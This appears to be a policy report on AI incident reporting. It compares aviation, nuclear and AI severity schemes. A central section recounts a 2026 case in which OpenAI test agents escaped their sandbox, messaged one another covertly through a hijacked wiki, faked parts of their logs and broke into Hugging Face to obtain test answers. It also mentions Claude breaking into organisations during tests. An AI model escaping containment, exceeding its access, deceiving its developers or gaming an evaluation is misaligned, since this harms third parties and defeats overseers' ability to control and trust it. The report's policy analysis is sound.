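The United States has a separate channel for people who might not want to tell their regulator about a mistake. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, crew members and others. NASA does not regulate airlines, so pilots can report errors to an agency that has no power over their licences.

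The records combine coded fields with a written account. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a record of a flight control computer failure that also disabled the display units, in icing conditions and poor visibility. An engineer can learn from such a record how several causes combined.

A similar service for AI could let the Lisbon pharmacist report the bad dose without involving her employer or the company. Engineers at AI developers could also use it to report close calls that the law doesn't require anyone to disclose. Sidhu and colleagues still list support for voluntary reporting outside the mandatory rules as an open problem. Proposals for a "safe harbour" go further and would protect AI developers themselves as well as individual staff.

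### How a new definition more than doubled a count

Aviation has had trouble with definitions too, even more than 50 years after Annex 13 was adopted. A runway incursion is, roughly, the presence of something on a runway that should not be there. According to AIN's *New runway incursion rules* (2007), countries used at least 20 different definitions of the term until ICAO adopted a common one in November 2005.

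The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) helped ICAO write the definition but did not adopt it until October 2007. Before then, it counted an event as an incursion only if an aircraft was in potential conflict with the intruder (FAA, 2008). A van crossing an empty runway without permission was classed as a "surface incident". Under ICAO's definition, the same crossing is an incursion whether or not an aircraft is near.

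Dillingham (2008), in *Aviation Safety*, testimony to Congress from its audit office, shows what happened to the count in the first three quarters of the fiscal year:

| | 2007, old definition | 2008, old definition | 2008, ICAO definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway incursions | 275 | 293 | 712 |

A reader who compared the published totals would have seen a rise of about 160%, when the real rise was 7%. Even Dillingham's ranking of the worst airports combined years counted under the two definitions.

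The FAA avoided lasting confusion partly because it had always recorded surface incidents, so analysts could still calculate the total under the old definition. It also helped that the change did not affect the most serious categories, so their figures remained comparable. There were 24 serious incursions in fiscal 2007 and 23 in fiscal 2008 up to mid-September. Because airport towers count take-offs and landings, Dillingham could calculate that incursions per million operations had risen by 10% under the old definition.

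AI authorities could easily copy the first two precautions. If they keep the facts of each case as well as its label, they can count old cases again when a definition changes. The rate is harder to copy without usage figures from AI companies.

### Where the analogy fails

Annex 13 works partly because each state can identify its role. The roles are much less clear for an AI product, as the Lisbon case shows:

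| Role in Annex 13 | Jet in Croatia | Dosing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State of occurrence | Croatia | Portugal, and perhaps every other country with the update |
| State of registry | Ireland | None |
| State of the operator | Poland | Portugal if the hospital is the operator, Canada if the company is |
| State of design | Brazil | Canada |
| State of manufacture | Brazil | Canada, or no clear equivalent |

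One faulty update could create thirty states of occurrence, each with a duty to investigate. They could delegate the investigation to Canada, the developer's home country, but they might hesitate to let it lead an inquiry into its own company. Annex 13 also does not require immediate notice to every country where the same type of aircraft flies. For AI, the countries using the same system may be the ones that most need a warning.

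Evidence is a bigger problem. After a crash, the state of occurrence usually has the wreckage and often the flight recorders, and the lead investigator has a right to unrestricted control of them. After an AI incident, Portugal would have only a hospital's screenshots. The logs and the earlier version of the model would probably be on the company's servers, perhaps in another country, and engineers could overwrite them during ordinary maintenance.

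Plane crashes are also easier to notice than some AI failures. Under Annex 13, a missing aircraft counts as an accident once the search ends, even if it hasn't been found. A hiring tool can reject qualified applicants for years without anyone noticing, and a confidential reporting system doesn't help if no one knows there is a problem.

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* borrows from aviation in its design for AIID, but identifies a further limit to copying it, which is that aviation accidents share a well-defined setting, whereas people can use AI for almost anything. A list of reportable events is feasible for runways and engines, but a single list for hospitals, courts, banks and chatbots would be either very long or very vague.

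Copying the definitions word for word would also leave out some of the most serious AI cases. Annex 13's definition of an accident excludes injuries that are self-inflicted or inflicted by another person. This makes sense for a fight on a plane, but in an AI scheme it would exclude a suicide that a chatbot encouraged or an attack that a model helped someone plan. The definition would also exclude discrimination.

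### Why supporters still favour it

Most supporters can make their case without claiming that the whole system would transfer. *Beyond Training* predicts that aviation's lessons will need "adjustments", and cites Vermeer's finding that older governance models, such as those for nuclear technology and the internet, offer only partial lessons for AI. A government could adopt ICAO's test for near misses or a confidential reporting channel without waiting for a treaty. It could also write separate lists of reportable events for hospitals and banks, which would make AI's many uses less of a problem.

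Supporters can also point out that aviation built its system slowly. ICAO adopted Annex 13 in 1951, but added rules for notifying and investigating serious incidents only in 1994, provisions on voluntary, non-punitive reporting in 2001, and the standard requiring an independent investigation authority in 2016. An early AI agreement could therefore be modest. Governments also already accept duties to notify one another about disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents. But aviation's slow pace may suit AI less well, since AI products change far more in a year than airliners do.

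The annex has recently become a better match for AI in one respect. Since 26 November 2026 it has covered certain remotely piloted aircraft, whose pilot may be far from the crash site. Investigators may now examine the remote pilot station and the data link as evidence. A country where such an aircraft crashes is in roughly the same position as Portugal with a model on a Canadian company's servers, because the controls are somewhere else.

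Annex 13 also requires any state, on request, to give the investigating state the relevant information it has. A similar rule for AI would help Portugal only if Canadian law required the company to keep its logs and let the Canadian authorities obtain them. Otherwise, Portugal could notify Canada within the hour and still not learn which hospitals had received the update.

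## The OpenAI–Hugging Face breach and whether reports should wait for harm

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, but California officials said it fell below their state's reporting threshold. Nobody was killed or injured, so the case bears on whether a duty to report should begin only after serious harm.

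### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them, and had put the models in a test environment that should have had no internet access. The models got online anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to get them, though nobody had told the models to attack another company.

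Hugging Face disclosed the attack before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a weekend intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. The agent had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose model was responsible.

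On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the breach. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it clarified that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, a detail that mattered a great deal under EU law.

A longer account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), followed on 26 August and traced the problem back to May.

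| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between them |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the messages, and some of the internet access |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident, and later resumes testing |
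| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Someone at OpenAI had therefore seen warning signs about six weeks before the breach. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

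Outsiders have not been able to fully check this part of the story. METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, investigated with OpenAI's permission. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

### Why California did not require a report

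Three of the four categories in California's SB 53 require physical injury, death or catastrophic harm. The breach involved none of these.

The remaining category, the fourth, covers a model that deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, break it into three elements and find each uncertain. The table combines their arguments with facts that emerged later.

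| Element | Reasons to think it is met | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and, according to METR, faked parts of their activity logs | They may simply have used every available means to finish the task |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour | The test measured hacking in a closed environment, and did not call for deception or attacks on real companies | OpenAI had asked for hacking and turned off safeguards |
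| The behaviour demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents carried out a cyberattack that no human directed, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot" | Financial losses were limited, and the event was far from causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |

The second element is probably the easiest to satisfy. The statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception, and a hacking test is not obviously one of those. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, reporting that the law expressly leaves out the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

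The first element looks stronger than it did in July, when Arnold and Llerena noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The faked logs suggest that some did. But in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters describes a conference talk in which OpenAI staff indicated that concealment was not the main problem, since some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that their actions were illegitimate.

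The third element is the hardest. SB 53 lists both hacking without human oversight and escaping a developer's control as dangerous conduct, so the dispute is about scale. Arnold and Llerena think a breach with no injuries and little financial loss is too remote from mass casualties to settle the point. A prosecutor could answer that the law requires only that the event demonstrate a greater risk, which a small attack can do.

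At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under California law. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report of every cyber incident at an AI company. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their full reports, so he may not have known about the faked logs.

Arnold and Llerena object to this sequence. An authority needs facts to decide whether an event shows deception or greater risk, but SB 53 requires the developer to report those facts only if the event has already met that test.

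However, a duty to report would have added little in this case. If OpenAI "discovered" the incident on 20 July, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois, whose laws take effect in January 2027, would have fallen on 23 July. A report could have come before the breach only if the unapproved internet access in May had been reportable. With a 15-day deadline, the report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the agents reached Hugging Face.

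The political response has been less settled than the legal one. California's Attorney General announced an investigation into the hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, defended it in July as meaningful but later argued that his stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

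### Why the EU received one

OpenAI's duty to report in the EU came from Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission (2025) expressly left this duty out of its draft guidance on Article 73, so the detailed examples in that guidance do not determine how the duty applied to the breach.

The breach does not fit well under any of the four harms in the AI Act. Nobody's health suffered. A model-hosting platform may not count as critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, so any disruption was reversible. The stolen data could conceivably support a claim about privacy rights, and the clean-up cost money, but the known facts hardly support calling either a serious harm.

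The OECD's lower threshold is much easier to meet. The automated explanation in the OECD's AIM entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), attributes the attack directly to a malfunction during testing and treats the compromise of Hugging Face's infrastructure as actual harm. The OECD cautions that AIM's entries do not represent its official views.

The EU fills much of this gap outside the Act. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models and Measure 9.3 of the voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, add serious cybersecurity breaches to the events that developers should report. The code allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Hugging Face attack fits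 the cybersecurity category well. But a developer that had not signed the code could point out that the Act's definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches.

Küsters argues that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the model mainly responsible was an unreleased research model and the test was internal. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and he reads Article 55 as likewise applying only to models already on the market.

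There are two replies. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was available in Europe, so OpenAI had reporting duties for it. OpenAI's August account partly supports this. The research model's agents led the attack, but Sol's agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI would therefore have had something to report even if its duties covered only Sol.

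The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions (MLex, 2026). The drafters presumably had planned trials in mind, and lawyers disagree about whether a test counts as real-world testing if the model escapes. A court could reasonably hold that an attack on a live company is no longer just a test, but it could also hold that a real-world test must be intentional.

Bastians and Herbosch's doubt about later breaches is easy to understand if the Act applied to this case because Sol was involved. If the research model had acted alone, Hugging Face would have suffered nearly the same attack, but OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting it. California's law does not have this gap, because its definition covers unreleased models and its report form includes a question about internal use. The obstacle to requiring a report under that law was the lack of injury.

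OpenAI notified the AI Office, but some European politicians felt they had heard too late. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* quotes Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI: "We learned of it from a corporate blog". He may have been speaking for Parliament rather than the AI Office.

The AI Office continued to pursue the matter after the notification. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had broken into three organisations during tests, both voluntarily gave the office documents. It found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). In early December the Commission was reportedly preparing formal investigations that could begin that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson would confirm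 only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research, so the exemption for testing may not fully protect the companies.

### RubyGems and the German wiki

In two other OpenAI incidents, the harm was smaller or the facts were disputed. In May, OpenAI agents used RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers revealed this in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims.

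In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report by 18 September. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

In the other incident, agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another. They wrote about 18,000 posts over two months. Outside researchers found the activity, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, weeks after its leaders had learned of it.

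| Incident | Known consequences | Who made it public | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents took data and credentials from another company | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Yes |
| RubyGems | Disputed | Independent researchers | None by 18 September |
| German wiki | Agents occupied the site for two months, with no measurable harm | Outside researchers, then OpenAI | Yes according to The Next Web, no according to Euractiv |

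The conflicting accounts of the wiki seem to come from the same Commission comments, in which a spokesperson said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box". The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that he confirmed the filing but would not give its date. If that is right, OpenAI reported an event with no measurable harm but did not report one that might have been an attempted attack. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI accepts what happened on the wiki but disputes the researchers' account of RubyGems.

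This matters for proposals to make an observable event, rather than harm, the trigger for reporting. Suppose the law required a report whenever a model entered another organisation's computer system without permission. The Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify. The wiki case would qualify if the agents had no right to post there, but that would be hard to establish for a site anyone could edit. The RubyGems case would remain uncertain until someone worked out what the agents had tried to do. Such a rule would remove disputes about how bad the damage was, but people could still disagree about what the agents did and whether they had permission.

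### Proposals for earlier reports

Supporters of earlier reporting argue that if the law requires a report only after many people have died or $1 billion has been lost, the government will usually have heard already. Arnold and Llerena would therefore make model theft and loss of control reportable even without harm. They would not require either one for an incident to be reportable, because developers can argue for a long time about what counts as "control".

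Arnold and Llerena would instead base the reporting duty on information that is likely to change the government's or the public's view of the risks. This includes unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and security failures. The duty would clearly cover the Hugging Face breach, but "unexpected" is not much easier to apply than "deceptive", and a developer could say that it had expected some cheating. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to be able to refine the list by rule, which would help only if the rules named specific events.

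They also want the laws to focus more on unreleased models, since developers tend to use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the research organisation GovAI, takes a similar view. Its seven recommendations are to:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
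3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. make it easier to establish whose agent was responsible
5. specify which data developers must keep
6. try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly
7. require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

The Hugging Face case supports several of these recommendations. With better attribution, Hugging Face could have learned whose agents it was fighting, which it still did not know when it disclosed the attack. An independent inquiry with a wider remit could have examined what OpenAI's staff saw in May. The last recommendation addresses a problem in the EU, where OpenAI had to tell the AI Office but had no general duty to share what it learned with other developers.

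OpenAI has asked for a stronger law, although it lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wants California to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or gaining access to confidential information. Both examples are reasonably observable. The company also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

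| Proposal or scheme | What it would cover | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Llerena | Theft, loss of control and other informative events, including those involving unreleased models | Recommendations from July 2026 |
| GovAI | Near misses, and incidents in training, testing and internal use | Recommendations from September 2026 |
| OpenAI's request to California | Monitoring for break-ins and similar events during development | Public request from August 2026 |
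| OpenAI's own disclosure framework | Examples of models behaving in unintended ways | Voluntary; published in September 2026 with six reports |
| Federal guide for AI developers | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary; published in October 2026 |
| White House reporting process | Breaches, hacks and other incidents | Under design by a defence official |

Most of this is advice, and the schemes already in use are voluntary. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* commits the company to tracking, investigating and disclosing unexpected or concerning behaviour. This is better than waiting for outsiders to find it, but OpenAI can change the disclosure rules because it writes them itself.

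In July, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded to the same events by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act, which concerns control more than reporting. It would require developers of the most expensive models to be able to slow them down or turn them off.

### The costs of reporting earlier

The case for waiting for harm is stronger than the Hugging Face breach might suggest. The public learned of that breach within days of its discovery, and SB 53 played no part in the disclosure. Reports also take time to read. The AI Office unit that evaluates the most capable models had 36 staff in late July, and officials who have to read about every strange thing a model does in testing may miss an important one.

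Requiring reports of near misses would produce many of them. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, according to Arnold and Llerena. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the improvised message board in OpenAI's systems and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. If each agent's attempt to get around a restriction counted as a near miss, one test could produce more than a thousand reports. A sensible rule would group the attempts by cause and require one report for each group.

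Near misses are also hard to define. Aviation's test is how many defences remained, and by that test what happened in May was fairly clearly a near miss. Once an agent had reached the internet against its instructions, little except its own behaviour and the security of other people's systems could keep it out of them. But two engineers could disagree about whether an agent that only probed the edges of its test environment counts as a near miss.

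The usual reply is to ask for less information about smaller events. Arnold and Llerena suggest a wide duty to file simple reports, with the narrower legal categories reserved for more demanding disclosures. If a full report would get in the way of stopping an incident, the company could send a short notice first and the rest later. Many other events could go into periodic summaries. OpenAI's own findings show how such tiers might work:

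| What OpenAI found | Possible duty |
|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers | Notice within days, then a full report and an independent investigation |
| Agents entered accounts on other services but only read what was there | Short notice, with details on request |
| An agent reached the internet against its restrictions | Entry in a periodic summary |
| Agents tried to cheat inside the test environment | Yearly count |

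This would keep the workload down, but the third row describes what happened in late May, which was the best chance to prevent the breach. If the next summary was due in September, the warning would have arrived two months too late. One solution would be to move an event up a tier if it happens again after the company thinks it has fixed the cause. OpenAI's agents regained internet access on 8 July, so this rule could have led to a notice around the time of the attack. To prevent the attack, the company would also have had to stop testing while it investigated.

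A more serious objection is that reporting could discourage testing. OpenAI found out what its models could do because it ran a hard test with the safeguards off. A developer that expected an investigation after every escape might run fewer or easier tests. Arnold and Llerena recognise this risk, especially where a duty to report depends on a risk assessment that the company can choose to do badly. They would set minimum standards for the assessments and let companies submit anonymous, combined reports. The minimum standards seem more promising than the anonymous reports, because so few companies train the largest models that a reader could often guess which one had filed a report.

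GovAI's safe harbour addresses the same worry more directly, but whether it helped would depend on its details. A narrow version could prevent a regulator from using a prompt and honest report as grounds for a fine, while leaving Hugging Face free to sue for its losses. A wider one could let a company escape responsibility by reporting quickly, which would be hard to justify to the victims.

The current incentives need attention because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, companies that disclose information under the mostly voluntary system attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave documents to the AI Office and may now face formal investigations. Their breaches were public anyway, so this does not prove that candour hurt them, but other developers could easily conclude that it did. According to act legal, the Commission has given an assurance that filing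 a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this gives developers only limited comfort.

The remaining objection is cost. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told *Fortune* that similar requirements could create a "moat" around established developers if California eventually applied them to smaller ones. This is a fair concern about continuous monitoring, which requires staff and computing power, but a much weaker argument against sending a short notice about an attack the company already knows about.

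On balance, the 2026 cases support requiring a developer to send a short notice when its model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, even if the model is unreleased or nobody can yet measure the harm. Companies can usually confirm such access before they can estimate the damage. OpenAI's review had found only a small number of such cases by late July, so the number of notices should be manageable. The case for requiring reports of every near miss is less certain, because nobody outside the companies knows how many there are.

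### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a count of warning signs that led to no harm. Suppose a developer recorded 200 unapproved internet connections in a year, and two led to attacks on other companies. An authority could read 200 short reports to catch those two. If 20,000 connections had led to only two attacks, it would need a better trigger for reporting. OpenAI probably has much of this data, since it searched its old training and test records after the breach.

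Such a count would include only what companies detect. Küsters notes that OpenAI's monitoring missed the agents' activity for about two months, and outsiders found the wiki. Investigators would therefore need to search a sample of old records for events that nobody noticed at the time. If most serious incidents had no earlier warning that staff could have recognised, better monitoring would do more good than a wider duty to report.

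Europe and California can also be compared, because the EU's code asks for reports of serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt, while California mostly requires reports only after injury or catastrophe. If the AI Office used its reports to warn other companies or get faults fixed before they spread, that would be good evidence for the European approach. Merely receiving reports of events already in the news would be much weaker evidence. To judge this, researchers would need to know when each report arrived and what officials did next, but the Commission has so far declined to give even the date of the wiki report.

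The effect on testing is the hardest to measure. Researchers could compare how many difficult safety tests developers run before and after a new duty takes effect, but the tests change quickly and few companies run them. A safe harbour pilot might produce clearer results. If companies in the pilot began to report events that neither journalists nor victims had discovered, fear of punishment had probably kept some incidents hidden.

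## Whether severity ratings from different schemes can be compared

If developers had to send early notices, authorities would probably receive more reports than they could read at once. Many would use severity ratings to decide which to read first, and governments might quote those ratings to one another. Both uses require officials in different countries to mean much the same thing by "severe". They often don't, partly because their scales measure different things and partly because people disagree even when they use the same scale.

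### What a rating can measure

Suppose a fire destroys an empty school at night. Nobody is hurt, but the same fire at noon could have killed hundreds of people. Its severity depends on what the scale measures:

| Measure | The school fire | A scheme that uses this measure |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done | No injuries, large property loss | MIT AI Incident Tracker |
| Harm that was possible | Hundreds of deaths | Aviation's European risk scheme |
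| Number of people affected | 500 pupils without classrooms | DORA's threshold for bank clients |
| Reversibility | Builders can replace the school | The EU AI Act's condition for infrastructure |
| Response needed | Every fire engine in town | The US cyber scoring system's priority levels |

Two officials could therefore give the fire very different ratings without either making a mistake.

### The OECD and MIT levels

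The OECD's five levels (hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster) have no numerical thresholds, and Perset and Aranda leave each country to decide what "serious" means.

The MIT tracker rates each incident separately in 13 categories of harm, from 1 ("Negligible") to 5 ("Catastrophic"). According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, ten of the categories are based on CSET's harm taxonomy, and the tracker's developers added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation.

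MIT FutureTech, a research group, has published thresholds for the original ten categories, which it used to ask experts about future AI risks. The tracker's scale has the same level names and a common origin, though its exact thresholds may differ. Three of the categories show how the levels work:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data |
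| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance or global loss of privacy |

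The numbers make these levels easier to apply than the OECD's, but the bands are very wide. "Casualties" presumably means deaths, because severe injuries without deaths belong in level 2. If so, one death gets the same rating as 99, and 200 deaths get the same rating as 900,000. A loss of $50 billion falls into a gap between levels 4 and 5. Wide bands suit a survey about possible catastrophes, but they do little to distinguish between the everyday incidents that would make up most of an authority's reports.

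Some categories use few numbers to define their levels. Under differential treatment, for example, a rater has to distinguish "noticeable bias" (level 1) from "clear to systemic discrimination" (level 2).

### The nuclear scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is probably the best-known public severity scale that many governments share. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990, and almost 80 countries now have an official responsible for it.

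INES has seven levels, and each is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl was rated 7 and Three Mile Island 5. An event that kills one person through radiation is rated at least 4.

The rules are in the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009). An official rates an event in up to three areas and uses the highest result:

- the effect on people and the environment
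- damage to the barriers that contain radiation inside a large facility
- failures of "defence in depth", the layers of protection meant to prevent an accident

The third area covers near misses. If INES counted only actual harm, most events would be rated zero and the scale would be of little use. But an event with no actual consequences cannot be rated above 3, however bad it might have been.

The manual also bases ratings on how many people were exposed. If one member of the public receives a radiation dose above 10 millisieverts, the event is rated at least 2. Ten such people raise the minimum to 3, and 100 raise it to 4. For large releases, officials measure the radioactive material that escaped instead of the doses people received, because a quick evacuation can keep doses low even after a severe accident. They also ignore the size of the emergency response, since some countries take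 more precautions than others.

INES is far more detailed than any AI scale, yet the IAEA warns against using it to compare safety between countries. Countries differ in how they report minor events, and serious events are too rare to produce useful statistics. The IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* adds that the scale should not trigger emergency action. It is meant to explain an event to the public quickly and in consistent terms, with a provisional rating if the facts are still unclear.

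In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) found that INES ratings were inconsistent with both the financial damage from nuclear accidents and the radiation released. They collected 174 accidents but could find ratings for only 72. For Fukushima's rating to match its cost, it would have needed to be between 10 and 11, but the scale stops at 7. The IAEA could fairly reply that INES does not measure cost. Still, even a scale with a long manual and decades of use can mislead people who use it to measure something it wasn't designed for.

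### A medical chatbot in three countries

A hypothetical case shows how far AI incident schemes can diverge. A leading AI developer updates its medical chatbot, which then recommends excessive doses of a heart drug. Over one weekend, 40,000 people in Ireland, Canada and the United States see the advice. One person in Ireland and one in Canada spend several days in hospital and recover.

| Scheme | What matters most | Likely result |
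|---|---|---|
| OECD | Harm to health | Incident, or serious incident if the country considers a hospital stay serious |
| EU AI Act definition | Serious harm to health | Serious incident, under the Commission's draft guidance |
| MIT FutureTech table | Injuries without a death; harmful misinformation seen by thousands | Level 2 of 5, "Minor" |
| AIID's older CSET scale | Grave injuries, including ones that nearly happened | "Severe", or "critical" if many people nearly died |
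| INES, by analogy | Fewer than four serious injuries, no deaths | Level 3 of 7, "serious incident" |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Not a critical safety incident |

The comparison with INES is loose. INES does not cover patients given the wrong radiation dose during treatment, which is probably the closest nuclear equivalent.

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* sets out the older scale, which gives each incident one overall rating. CSET's annotators rated only six of 100 incidents "severe". The chatbot would therefore be near the top of that list, but only "Minor" on the MIT FutureTech table. The number of people injured makes no difference on that table either. If 2,000 people had gone to hospital and all had survived, the physical harm would still be level 2.

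The result can also depend on which users an official knows about. An American official who knew only about American users would see no injuries, so the event would look like a hazard, while in Ireland the same fault would look like a serious incident.

These differences affect how soon anyone reads the report. Suppose it reaches an authority on Monday morning with three others:

| Report | MIT FutureTech table | Older CSET scale |
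|---|---|---|
| A warehouse robot kills a worker | 3 | Severe |
| A pricing error costs a retailer $5 million | 3 | Probably moderate |
| A system leaks 20,000 patients' records | 3 | Probably moderate |
| The chatbot gives wrong doses | 2 | Severe |

On the MIT levels, the official would read about the chatbot last, after the retailer's loss, but on the older scale it would tie for first. Neither scale's levels depend on whether the chatbot is still giving the wrong doses, which is what an emergency responder most needs to know. The rating could also affect whether other governments get involved, because the escalation criteria Gomez and colleagues propose set their severity threshold at level 4.

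### How often raters agree

These comparisons assume that everyone would apply a given scale in the same way, but an early check of the MIT tracker's automated ratings suggests otherwise. In April 2025, Mylius reported spot-checks in which the severity ratings for about 20% of incidents seemed to differ from a human's by one or two points. On a five-level scale, two points can separate "Minor" from "Severe". The differences were more common in categories defined by wording than in those defined by numbers. A few differences were much larger, in some cases because the original reports were sparse or inconsistent.

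That leaves roughly 80% of incidents without such a difference, which sounds reassuring. But raters can agree often by luck when one answer is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. Suppose two officials, Ana and Ben, each sort the same 100 reports:

| | Ben: urgent | Ben: not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: urgent** | 10 | 10 |
| **Ana: not urgent** | 10 | 70 |

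They agree on 80 reports. Each calls 20% of reports urgent, so if they had chosen at random at that rate, they would both have said "urgent" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and "not urgent" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Chance alone would therefore produce 68% agreement. Kappa is the improvement on chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Ana and Ben's 0.375 is low because they agreed on only 10 of the 30 reports that at least one of them considered urgent.

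Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference in real data. Popchanovska and colleagues had two annotators label the responses to 300 AI incidents. The annotators agreed on about 97% of records for the label covering court and police interventions, and on about the same share for the label covering protections against conflicts of interest. Kappa was 0.91 for the first label but only 0.17 for the second. Only one record received the second label from both annotators.

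For ordered scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement between levels 1 and 4 more heavily than one between levels 2 and 3. The MIT AI Risk Repository used this version in June 2026, when two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rated ten incidents using the same reports and instructions. Their kappa for harm severity was 0.31, which researchers conventionally call "fair" agreement.

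Other studies have measured agreement on related judgments:

| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mengesha and colleagues | Whether an incident matched a question about chatbots | Kappa 0.68 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Whether an incident matched a question about injuries from self-driving vehicles | Kappa 0.56 |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Risk level under the EU AI Act | Weighted kappa 0.56 |
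| MIT AI Risk Repository | Severity of harm, in ten categories | Weighted kappa 0.31 |
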